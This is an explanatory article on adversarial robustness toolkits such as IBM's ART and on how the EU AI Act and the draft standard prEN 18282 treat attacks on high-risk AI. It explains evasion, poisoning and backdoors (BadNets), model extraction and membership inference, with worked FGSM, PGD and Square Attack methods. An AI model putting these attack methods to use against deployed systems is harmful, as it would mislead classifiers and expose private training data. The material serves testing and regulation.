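# Requiring Adversarial Robustness Toolkits for High-Risk AI: What They Test and What They Miss

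## What is an adversarial attack, and what is a robustness toolkit?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate attempt to make the model err or to extract something its owner wants to keep private. A robustness toolkit is a software library that runs ready-made attacks and measures the results. Researchers wrote the early toolkits for one another, to compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has since given them a second possible use. It requires providers of some AI systems to make them resistant to attack, and a toolkit's results are an obvious thing to show a regulator.

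An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. The standard example of an attack comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern of noise, shifting each colour value by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Random noise that faint would almost certainly not have changed the label. This pattern did because the researchers used the model's parameters to decide whether to raise or lower each value. Because the classifier's confidence was so high, a system that sends only low-confidence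 cases to a human would not have sent this one for review.

### Four families of attack

The panda is an example of evasion, in which the attacker changes only the input to a finished model. A fraudster could do the same by varying the size and timing of payments until a bank's fraud model stops flagging them. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes untargeted evasion, where any wrong answer will do, from targeted evasion, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. If C(x) is the class the model assigns to an input x, and δ is a change to that input, then in an untargeted attack the attacker looks for a small δ such that C(x + δ) ≠ C(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for a small δ such that C(x + δ) = y, where y is the class the attacker wants. The fraudster needs a targeted attack, but if the fraud model has only two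 possible answers, the two kinds are equivalent.

Their paper describes the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library that came out of IBM. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, an announcement of a later version, lists four threats, which are evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) traces the problem to an implicit assumption behind most machine learning, that the training data fairly represent the data the model will process in use. Somebody who can add material to the training data can break that assumption on purpose, and Nicolae and colleagues point out that a model's owner often does not fully control data from social media, crowdsourcing and sensors. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg added pictures of stop signs with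 a small sticker to a training set and labelled them as speed limits. The resulting model read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread most of those with the sticker. This is called a backdoor, and an ordinary accuracy test will miss it because the test images have no stickers. Some later versions leave every label correct, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. ART includes one of these, and its *art.attacks.poisoning* documentation shows that the default setting poisons a third of the training examples in the class under attack, which is a lot of access for an outsider to have.

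An extraction attack tries to copy the model itself. For example, a competitor might send many thousands of inputs to a paid prediction service, record the answers, and train a copy on the pairs. ART's *art.attacks.extraction* documentation lists three attacks. Two of them, Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets, work this way and produce approximate copies. The third aims to produce a copy that agrees with the original on every input, but it applies only to networks with two dense layers, which are tiny by commercial standards.

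Inference attacks try to extract information about a model's training data. The simplest kind, membership inference, tries to find out whether a given person's record was in the training set. If the training set consisted of patients with a particular disease, learning that someone's record was in it reveals their diagnosis. One of the attacks in ART's *art.attacks.inference.membership_inference* documentation uses a single rule, which is to guess that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly. This can work because models tend to do better on data they have already seen. Suppose a model is right on all of its training records and on 80% of new ones. On an even mix of the two, the rule correctly identifies all of the training records and 20% of the new ones, so it is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. IBM Research describes two further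 kinds of inference attack. Attribute inference fills in a missing detail, such as a salary, about someone whose record the attacker partly knows. Model inversion reconstructs a typical training example, and in IBM's demonstration it recovered recognisable handwritten digits.

Extraction and inference are both confidentiality attacks. The attacker uses a model's answers to recover its parameters or training data, and the model need not make any wrong decisions. One kind of attack can also help with another. IBM staff noted in slides for a meeting of LF AI (2020), the Linux Foundation's branch for AI projects, that a stolen copy of a model enables stronger evasion attacks on the original, because the thief can study the copy at leisure, and that the copy may also leak more private information.

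### What a test has to specify

Calling a model "robust" is almost meaningless without specifying the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. An applicant wants one approval and sees only a yes or a no. They can reword the purpose of the loan but can't easily invent ten years of employment, because the bank checks it. An aggrieved data scientist at the bank has the model's parameters and can edit its training data. The model may withstand the applicant's attacks but fail immediately against the data scientist's.

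Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model's inner workings, as the panda's makers did. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to the model's answers. Nicolae and colleagues describe how such an attacker can build a substitute model and hope that whatever fools it will also fool the real one, or estimate from the answers alone how the output responds to small changes in the input. They use "grey-box" for cases in between, where the attacker knows, say, the architecture or the training data but not the parameters. A company testing its own product can always run the white-box version, which is normally the harsher test.

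Most evasion tests reduce what the attacker "is able to do" to a single number, the perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change to an input that the test allows. The number is meaningful only with a way of measuring change, and the usual measures differ a lot. One limits how much any single value can change, so every pixel may shift a little. Another limits how many values can change, so a few pixels may change completely. A bright dot in the corner of a photograph exceeds a small budget under the first measure but fits easily within one under the second. Some attacks don't rely on a small ε. ART's adversarial patch, for example, covers part of the picture with a visible shape, and the tester sets its size and rotation instead.

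The size of ε matters as much as its type. The panda attack used an ε of 0.007. AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of evasion attacks, has a default ε of 0.3 in ART's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation. On pixel values that run from 0 to 1, that lets every pixel change by nearly a third of its range, which a person would see. Two reports could therefore both state that a model "passed AutoAttack" when one test was much harder than the other.

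Testers usually report results as one of two percentages. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still gets right under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal, which depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then flips 600 of those 900. Robust accuracy is 30%. If the tester attacked only the 900 images that the model had right, the success rate is 67%. A tester who counts all 1,000 as attempts gets 60%, or 70% if images that were wrong from the start and stay wrong count as successes. Each figure is correct under its own definition, but they are not comparable, so anyone writing a limit into a contract or a standard would have to specify which one they mean. Another measure is the average size of the change needed to flip the model's answer. ART includes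 a version called "empirical robustness".

### From CleverHans to ART

When each research group wrote its own version of an attack, a good result could mean that the model was robust or merely that the attack was badly programmed. To address this, Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel released an early toolkit called CleverHans in 2016, which provided reference versions of the known attacks. Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge in Tübingen released another, Foolbox, in 2017. It worked with several of the programming frameworks used to build models, and it looked for the smallest change to an input that would fool each model.

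IBM released ART in 2018, and it too began with evasion. When version 0.3.0 added a defence against poisoning, IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* described the existing tools as mostly focused on evasion. In 2019, version 1.0 extended the library from neural networks to conventional models such as decision trees, and from images to tables, the form in which most companies store their data. Version 1.4 added extraction and inference in 2020, so that one library covered all four families.

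IBM donated ART to the Linux Foundation's AI branch, now called LF AI & Data, in the same year. The library joined as an "incubation" project in June or July 2020 (the foundation's own pages differ), and LF AI (2020) announced the move on 22 September, once the legal formalities were complete. ART reached the foundation's "graduate" level in December 2021. By then its contributors and adopters included people from Microsoft, Intel, General Motors and MITRE, and Microsoft had built its own tool, Counterfit, partly on top of it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded some of the work. This history is relevant to a legal requirement because a regulator could point to ART without steering business to a single vendor.

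As of June 2026, the latest version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) was 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025. The *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page on Pepy.tech, which tracks Python packages, listed about 1.9 million downloads in total and 27,716 in the preceding month. Those figures include automated builds, so the number of users is much smaller. PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* page lists support for TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and GPy. Version 1.20.0 dropped support for MXNet and TensorFlow 1, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* notes.

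The index of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) documentation has 56 entries under evasion, but some attacks have a separate entry for each framework, so the entries cover 47 distinct attacks. The index also lags behind the code and lacks the two evasion attacks in NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0* notes, so 49 is a better figure. ART also has 11 poisoning attacks and 3 extraction attacks. It has at least 9 inference attacks: 3 for membership, 4 in ART's *attribute inference* documentation, and 2 more listed on the *Resources* page of NIST, the US standards institute, one for model inversion and one for reconstructing rows of the training data.

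About two thirds of the attacks in ART are evasion attacks, and most of those come from research on images. Only a handful target other kinds of data by design, including LowProFool for tabular data and a few attacks on speech recognition. Many of the general-purpose attacks will also run on a table of loan applications, but they use a definition of "small change" that researchers developed for pixels.

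### Models, systems and "high-risk"

A system that assesses loan applications can count as "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, which classifies systems by what people use them for, regardless of the technology. The category includes safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts, and systems for a list of sensitive purposes that includes recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams and assessing asylum claims.

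The "system" in that definition includes more than the model. A model is the trained function that turns an input, such as a CV, into an output, such as a score. The system also includes the parts that supply the model's inputs, use its outputs and retrain it. In a recruitment product, these would include the web form, the software that extracts text from a PDF, the cut-off score, the database, the staff accounts, the recruiter who reads the shortlist, and the routine that retrains the model each quarter on past hiring decisions. An attacker who guesses an administrator's password and lowers the cut-off has beaten the system without fooling the model. Conversely, a model may be easy to fool in the laboratory while the system around it resists the attack, perhaps because the upload form compresses every image and ruins the attacker's carefully designed noise, or because a person looks at each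 case before anything happens.

Toolkits attack models, but ART accepts any Python function that takes inputs and returns predictions, so a determined tester could wrap the PDF reader and the cut-off rule into such a function and attack them along with the model. The test would still leave out the passwords, the recruiter and the quarterly retraining. ART itself has had a weakness that attacking a model would not reveal. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* entry describes a flaw, in versions up to 1.20.1, through which a malicious model file could run code on the machine that loads it for testing. The model's robust accuracy has no bearing on this flaw, because the damage is done before the model has classified anything.

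## Does any law require high-risk AI to be tested with a toolkit?

No EU law requires high-risk AI to be tested with a toolkit. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) to make the system resilient to attack and to test it before selling it, but the Act doesn't specify a toolkit or a required score. The details are supposed to come from a European standard, which is still a draft.

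### What Article 15 requires

The rule on attacks is Article 15 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces in full. Its first paragraph requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's lifecycle. Paragraph 4 deals with accidents such as errors and faults. Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their weaknesses to change how they are used, what they produce or how well they work. This clearly covers a fraudster who probes a bank's model from outside, but less clearly covers an aggrieved data scientist at the bank who is authorised to open the model's files.

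Paragraph 5 also lists problems specific to AI: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with a pre-trained component that the provider builds on), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". Apart from model flaws, the list is close to ART's four families of attack, since extraction and inference are both confidentiality attacks. This similarity is largely why a toolkit looks like natural evidence of compliance.

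However, the paragraph requires the provider to take measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks, "where appropriate", without requiring a particular result. A toolkit score is mostly evidence about prevention. If a bank notices a strange run of near-identical loan applications, switches off automatic approval and sends the whole batch to its staff, it has detected an attack and responded to it, but the model's robust accuracy has not changed. The provider can also use "where appropriate" to justify leaving an attack out. For example, a bank that trains its model once, on its own repayment records, can argue that outsiders have no realistic way to poison those records.

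Article 15 contains little about measurement. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that lawmakers didn't think good ones existed. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested for, but the article doesn't prescribe a metric.

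Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The tests must also ensure that the system meets the Act's other technical requirements, including those in Article 15. The law therefore requires a pass mark but lets the provider choose it. A company that sells software for reading X-rays could run AutoAttack with an ε of 0.3 or 0.001, and could require the model to get 30% or 90% of the images right. It would have to defend its choices as appropriate, but the Act sets no figure for either.

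*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares Article 15 with Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must conduct and document adversarial testing, for example by red teaming, in which people or programs look freely for ways to make a system fail. The Act has no equally explicit requirement for a credit-scoring model. If a company builds a recruitment product on a model with systemic risk, both sets of rules apply, so the underlying model will have undergone adversarial testing. However, the testers will have been looking for large-scale dangers to the public, and probably not for ways to get a weak CV ranked first.

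### When the duty starts and who checks it

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them. Its preamble gives the late arrival of standards and national authorities as the reason. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, dates that the law firm Cuatrecasas also gives in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. As of December 2026, therefore, no provider has yet had to comply with Article 15.

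| Kind of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring, exams and asylum | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Stand-alone biometric systems | 2 December 2027 | An outside body, or the provider if it has followed harmonised standards |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law |

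For AI used for recruitment or credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system, whether or not it follows any standard. No outsider has to run an attack on the system, or read the results of one, before it goes on sale.

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without a notified body, if it follows the harmonised standards for that product. A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has designated to check products against EU law. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use this option only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, for all of the Act's technical requirements. There is no harmonised standard for cybersecurity yet, so these manufacturers can't assess their own products until there is one or the Commission issues its own specifications.

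After a system goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities supervise it. For a bank's credit-scoring system, this is normally the financial regulator. The 2026 amendment puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in sole charge of supervising some other systems, including most of those whose provider, or another company in the same group, also makes the general-purpose model inside. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and examine data. If a national authority suspects that one of these systems breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has four months to say what it intends to do. So if a provider assesses its own system, its toolkit report may go unread outside the company until an authority asks for it.

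Some systems will be exempt from the duty or subject to it in another form. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool that first reaches private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without an Article 15 test, while attacks improve. The European Parliament and Council also decided that Article 15 won't apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit specific requirements of the Act where the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection.

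### How resilient is resilient enough?

Machine learning researchers call resistance to deliberate attack "adversarial robustness", but Nolte and colleagues explain that Article 15 of the Act treats it as part of cybersecurity. The Act uses "robustness" only for resistance to unintentional causes of failure. For example, if a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, the new images might look slightly different from those in the training data, and a model that copes with this is robust in the Act's sense. An ART report with "robustness" in its title is therefore evidence for paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, but weak evidence at best for paragraph 4, on robustness.

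The distinction is also fairly new. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI put resilience to attack under "technical robustness", and the Commission's first draft of the AI Act moved it to cybersecurity. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, still puts it under robustness. The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act doesn't fit the new arrangement either, because its definition of a cyberthreat includes accidents.

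The required level of resilience is harder to determine. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower standard for attacks, because a provider controls its own mistakes better than other people's behaviour. That is plausible, although it relies heavily on three words. They also point out that nobody can anticipate every attack, and that the Act accepts some remaining risk as long as the total is acceptable. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the current state of the art, so a provider would have to revisit it regularly. This reading seems sensible, but it doesn't give providers a numerical target, and Nolte and colleagues leave thresholds to future work.

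Another difficulty is that the Act regulates systems, while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues argue that paragraph 5 requires providers to assess each component separately, including the training data, the pre-trained parts and the model, and then combine the results. On this reading, a toolkit supplies the model's entry in the provider's file. Combining the entries may be difficult because components can affect one another. An upload form that compresses images, for instance, can make the system safer than the model's score suggests, and other combinations could be more dangerous than either part alone. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that protections can depend on one another and recommend a formal description of how to evaluate a whole system.

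"Model flaws", the last item in paragraph 5's list, has no established meaning in machine learning. In ordinary software, a flaw usually means a programmer's mistake, but the other attacks on the list exploit models that are working as designed. The noise added to the panda image, for example, did not depend on a bug in GoogLeNet. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. To test whether a vulnerability is AI-specific, they propose imagining the AI model replaced with handwritten rules. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific.

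The experiment correctly classifies fooling an image classifier with faint noise as AI-specific and guessing an administrator's password as not. The malicious model files that could exploit the flaw in ART are a harder case. Handwritten rules need no model file, so the vulnerability disappears and counts as AI-specific, even though a security engineer would call it an ordinary software bug.

The choice of metric could change the result even if everyone agreed on what to test. Researchers often measure robustness as the gap between a model's accuracy on normal inputs and its accuracy under attack, where a smaller gap is better. If one model falls from 95% to 60% and another falls from 70% to 50%, the second looks more robust because its gap is smaller, but the first still gets more inputs right under attack. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks whichever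 metric makes its model look best. They ask for standards or Commission guidelines on how providers should choose a metric.

Article 15 also requires a system to perform "consistently" throughout its lifecycle but doesn't define the word. One option would be to measure how much robust accuracy varies over time, which would take more than a single toolkit run before launch. The robust accuracy of a model retrained every quarter will inevitably vary somewhat, so someone would have to decide how much variation is too much.

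### How a standard turns the duty into tests

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set only broad "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these standards from one or more of three recognised standards bodies. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, private organisations that work through a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who would have to show that the provider does not comply.

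Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one has to make its own case for compliance, and most companies will prefer the presumption of conformity that comes with following it. If a harmonised standard required running AutoAttack at a given ε, that attack would be close to compulsory in practice, even without being mentioned in the Act. This is the most likely way for Europe to end up with a toolkit requirement.

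The presumption covers only the requirements addressed by the standard, or by the part of it that a provider follows, as the European Commission notes in its request for the AI standards. Other routes don't depend on the AI standards. The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general security law for products with digital elements. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A certificate under the older Cybersecurity Act can have a similar effect, again only for the requirements it covers.

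Work on the standards is late. The Commission's first request, in 2023, set a deadline of 30 April 2025, and in 2025 the Commission replaced it with a new request that reflected the final Act. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, the drafting committee, and that about a dozen people from its staff and research centre reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They check whether a standard gives the level of protection that the law requires. But the Commission maintains that it has no power to interfere with technical content as long as a standard meets the legal objectives. The committee's experts would therefore decide which attacks to run, and with what budget.

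### The draft cybersecurity standard

The standard intended for paragraph 5 is prEN 18282 ("prEN" marks a draft). CEN-CENELEC published it in May 2026 as *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. The formal enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment on a draft, closed in July. The text carries a warning that it may change without notice.

The draft first requires the provider to identify what it has to protect, where the system is vulnerable, who or what threatens it, and which of the resulting risks matter (clauses 6 to 9). Clause 10 then covers the five problems in Article 15, with separate headings for each of the Act's five verbs, from preventing data poisoning to controlling the effects of model flaws. Another heading covers generative models. The draft therefore requires a good deal of work that no toolkit does.

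Clause 11, on testing, has headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, confidentiality, "model or algorithm exploitation", "composite and red-team testing", and the points in a system's life that trigger a test. The adversarial testing part has headings for identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and "attacker knowledge assumptions". White-box and black-box tests differ in how much the attacker knows, so the drafters have at least recognised that a result means little without that information.

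The clause also has a heading for "acceptance criteria", where a pass mark would go. In the table of contents, this part and the next clause both begin on page 39, which leaves little room for a table of minimum scores for different kinds of system. The draft has no normative references, so citing an outside document doesn't make it binding. A toolkit's manual or a published list of attacks could still appear as an example, but a provider would not have to follow it.

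Some of the definitions in the CEN-CENELEC draft will affect which tests count. It defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, and gives artificial noise in an image as an example. ART's evasion attacks produce almost exactly this when the tester sets a small ε, although real attackers may not keep their changes small. The draft separately defines "model evasion" as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. A testing clause based on adversarial examples would therefore require much less than one based on model evasion. The draft also covers more than image classifiers, since it defines prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text or data that a language model reads.

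The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, which protects the ordinary computers, networks and software around the AI. Those requirements still apply, but they come from other standards. In a recruitment product, the draft would cover a CV doctored to fool the model but not a weak administrator password. Article 15 covers "system vulnerabilities" of every kind, so a provider that followed prEN 18282 in full would gain a presumption of conformity for only part of paragraph 5.

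A provider can also replace one of the draft's own techniques with an alternative measure if the technique is "not reasonably attainable" for its system, but it must justify the change in the technical documentation. Some providers need this exception. A small company that rents a language model over the internet, for example, can't run a white-box attack on it because it never sees the parameters. But a company might also decide that a test is not reasonably attainable because it is expensive or likely to produce an embarrassing result. If the company assesses itself, nobody else has to read its justification before the product goes on sale.

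The law addresses part of the access problem. Under the amended Article 25, a high-risk provider and the supplier of a model or other component must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A provider that never asked its supplier for access would have a weak excuse for skipping a white-box test, though it is unclear how much access a small customer could get from a very large supplier.

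### The other standards, and who writes them

A separate project, prEN 18229-2, covers robustness in the Act's narrower sense, which concerns accidents. The standards bodies added a new Part 5 of the same series to their work programme in August 2026. The split between the robustness and cybersecurity projects follows the Act's own terms, so the cybersecurity draft is the better place to start looking for rules on adversarial attacks.

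The standard for quality management is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published the reference to it, the step that creates the presumption of conformity. The standard probably changes little for attack testing, although *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* claims that it "changes everything". A quality management system is the set of procedures by which a company plans, documents and checks its work. Article 17 of the Act requires it to include testing procedures, so an inspector could ask whether the company tests its models and how often, but the quality of the attacks in those tests is a matter for the cybersecurity standard.

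The people who answer that question will have a lot of influence, and outsiders can see little of their work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents. In August 2025, the Commission replied to an earlier request from the group for such documents, saying that the department responsible for AI did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing who the experts worked for. The drafts are sold, and the free sample of prEN 18282 ends before the testing clauses, so anyone who hasn't paid can see that there are acceptance criteria but not what they are.

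The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office publicised that request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions don't bind the Commission, and the Commission doesn't run the standards bodies, so any change in what the public can read may come too late for prEN 18282.

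### Official texts that name tools or attacks

Official bodies name tools and attacks more readily in non-binding documents. ETSI, one of the EU's three recognised standards bodies, lists attacks on AI systems in its technical report TR 104 066. ETSI publishes such reports for information, and following them creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written non-binding guides to the Act's requirements.

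Singapore has gone further by supplying companies with a toolkit. Its voluntary testing framework, AI Verify, included ART in its software, so participating companies could run ART's attacks without assembling the tests themselves. AI Verify sets no pass mark, so a company whose model failed most of the attacks could still satisfy the framework by running them correctly and reporting the results.

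## How does a toolkit test a model, step by step?

To test a model against evasion, a toolkit alters a set of inputs whose correct answers the tester knows, and counts how many the model still gets right. The tester makes the important decisions beforehand by choosing the model, the test data, a way to measure changes to the inputs, the perturbation budget ε and one or more attacks.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on 10,000 other images from the same collection. It classified 98.63% of these correctly before any attack. They then ran two white-box attacks at six budgets between 0.02 and 0.30, where the budget is the most that any single pixel could change on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the network classified an image of a 7 correctly with 99.86% confidence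 before the attack, but as a 1 with 70.69% confidence afterward.

### The attacker's problem

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. Most classifiers give each class a probability, and the usual loss is

L(x, y) = −log F_y(x)

where x is the input, y is the correct class and F_y(x) is the probability that the model gives to y. If the model gives the correct digit 99%, the loss is about 0.01. If it gives the correct digit 10%, the loss is about 2.3.

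A white-box attacker does the reverse of training. They leave the parameters alone and adjust the input to make the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the measure of change the tester has chosen. Most tests use either the largest change to any single value, written ℓ∞, or the straight-line distance between the two inputs, written ℓ₂. The altered input must also be a valid image, so the toolkit clips pixel values to the range 0 to 1. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for the class they want the model to predict.

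Finding an exact solution for a large network is usually infeasible because there are far too many possible changes to check. The attacks in a toolkit are different ways of finding a good approximate solution.

### One big step

Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the panda image, approximated the loss with a straight line. The gradient, g, is a list with one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For small changes,

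L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under the ℓ∞ measure, each δᵢ can be anything between −ε and +ε, and it appears in only one term of the sum. The attacker can therefore choose each one separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. The whole attack is then

δ = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ, and it needs only one gradient calculation per image.

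A linear classifier shows why such faint changes can have a large effect. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive score means "cat" while a negative one means "dog". Suppose also that the average size of a weight is 0.01 and that ε is 8/255, which is eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. An attacker who moves every value in the harmful direction shifts the score by

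3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Random noise of the same size moves each value up or down by 8/255 on the toss of a coin, so most of the effects cancel out. If the weights are all about the same size, the typical shift is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

For example, a picture might score 0.9, which the usual formula converts to a 71% probability of "cat". Random noise leaves that probability at about 71%, but the attack lowers the score to about −0.06, which changes the answer to "dog".

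The attacker's advantage over random noise in this example is a factor of √3,072, or about 55. It grows with the square root of the number of input values, regardless of ε or the size of the weights. It would be about 388 for a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, but only about 4.5 for a loan application with 20 numerical entries. Real models aren't linear, but this probably helps explain why images are such easy targets.

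### Many small steps

In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes. A direction that raises the loss at the original image may stop doing so halfway to the limit, and FGSM takes no account of that. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes a small step of size α, recalculates the gradient and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = project(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

Here gₜ is the gradient at the current version of the image, and "project" means bringing the result back within the budget. Nicolae and colleagues give the rule for each measure. Under ℓ∞, the toolkit trims each value separately. If a pixel started at 0.40, ε is 0.15 and a step takes it to 0.555, the toolkit trims it to 0.55. Under ℓ₂, the toolkit shrinks the whole change in proportion until it fits the budget. Many versions of PGD also start from a random point within the budget, so a second run can find something the first one missed.

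Hummel and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01 with a random start. These are the accuracies they measured for the digit reader:

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% | 21.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.3 |

At ε = 0.02, the model's accuracy is nearly the same under both attacks, presumably because the gradient barely changes over such a short distance. At 0.15, the accuracies differ by almost 28 percentage points on the same model, images and budget. The random start contributed little to this gap, since five different starts gave PGD accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%.

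Even the PGD figures may slightly overstate the model's robustness. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.20, but at ε = 0.15 the permitted range is 0.30 wide, so a pixel that starts near one end can't reach the other. More steps might have found more failures. A report that gives only "PGD, ε = 0.15" leaves out settings that could change the result.

Hummel and colleagues also tried a simple defence, rounding every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the image entered the network. On the images PGD had altered at ε = 0.15, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.6%. But PGD had altered those images to fool the network without rounding, and an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt the attack to it.

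### Attacks that don't need the gradient

In ART, the tester wraps the model in a short piece of code that specifies the valid range of inputs. White-box attacks also need the wrapper to calculate gradients, which isn't always possible. If the tester can supply only an ordinary Python function, as with the combined PDF reader and scoring model described earlier, only black-box attacks will run on it directly.

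The Square Attack is one of these. It uses the scores that the model gives to each class, and it works by trial and error:

1. It adds vertical stripes to the image, with each colour value moved up or down by the full ε.
2. It picks a square at a random position and sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε for each colour.
3. It sends the new image to the model. If the correct class's lead over the nearest wrong class has shrunk, it keeps the square, and otherwise it discards it.
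4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with gradually smaller squares until the model gives a wrong answer or the queries run out.

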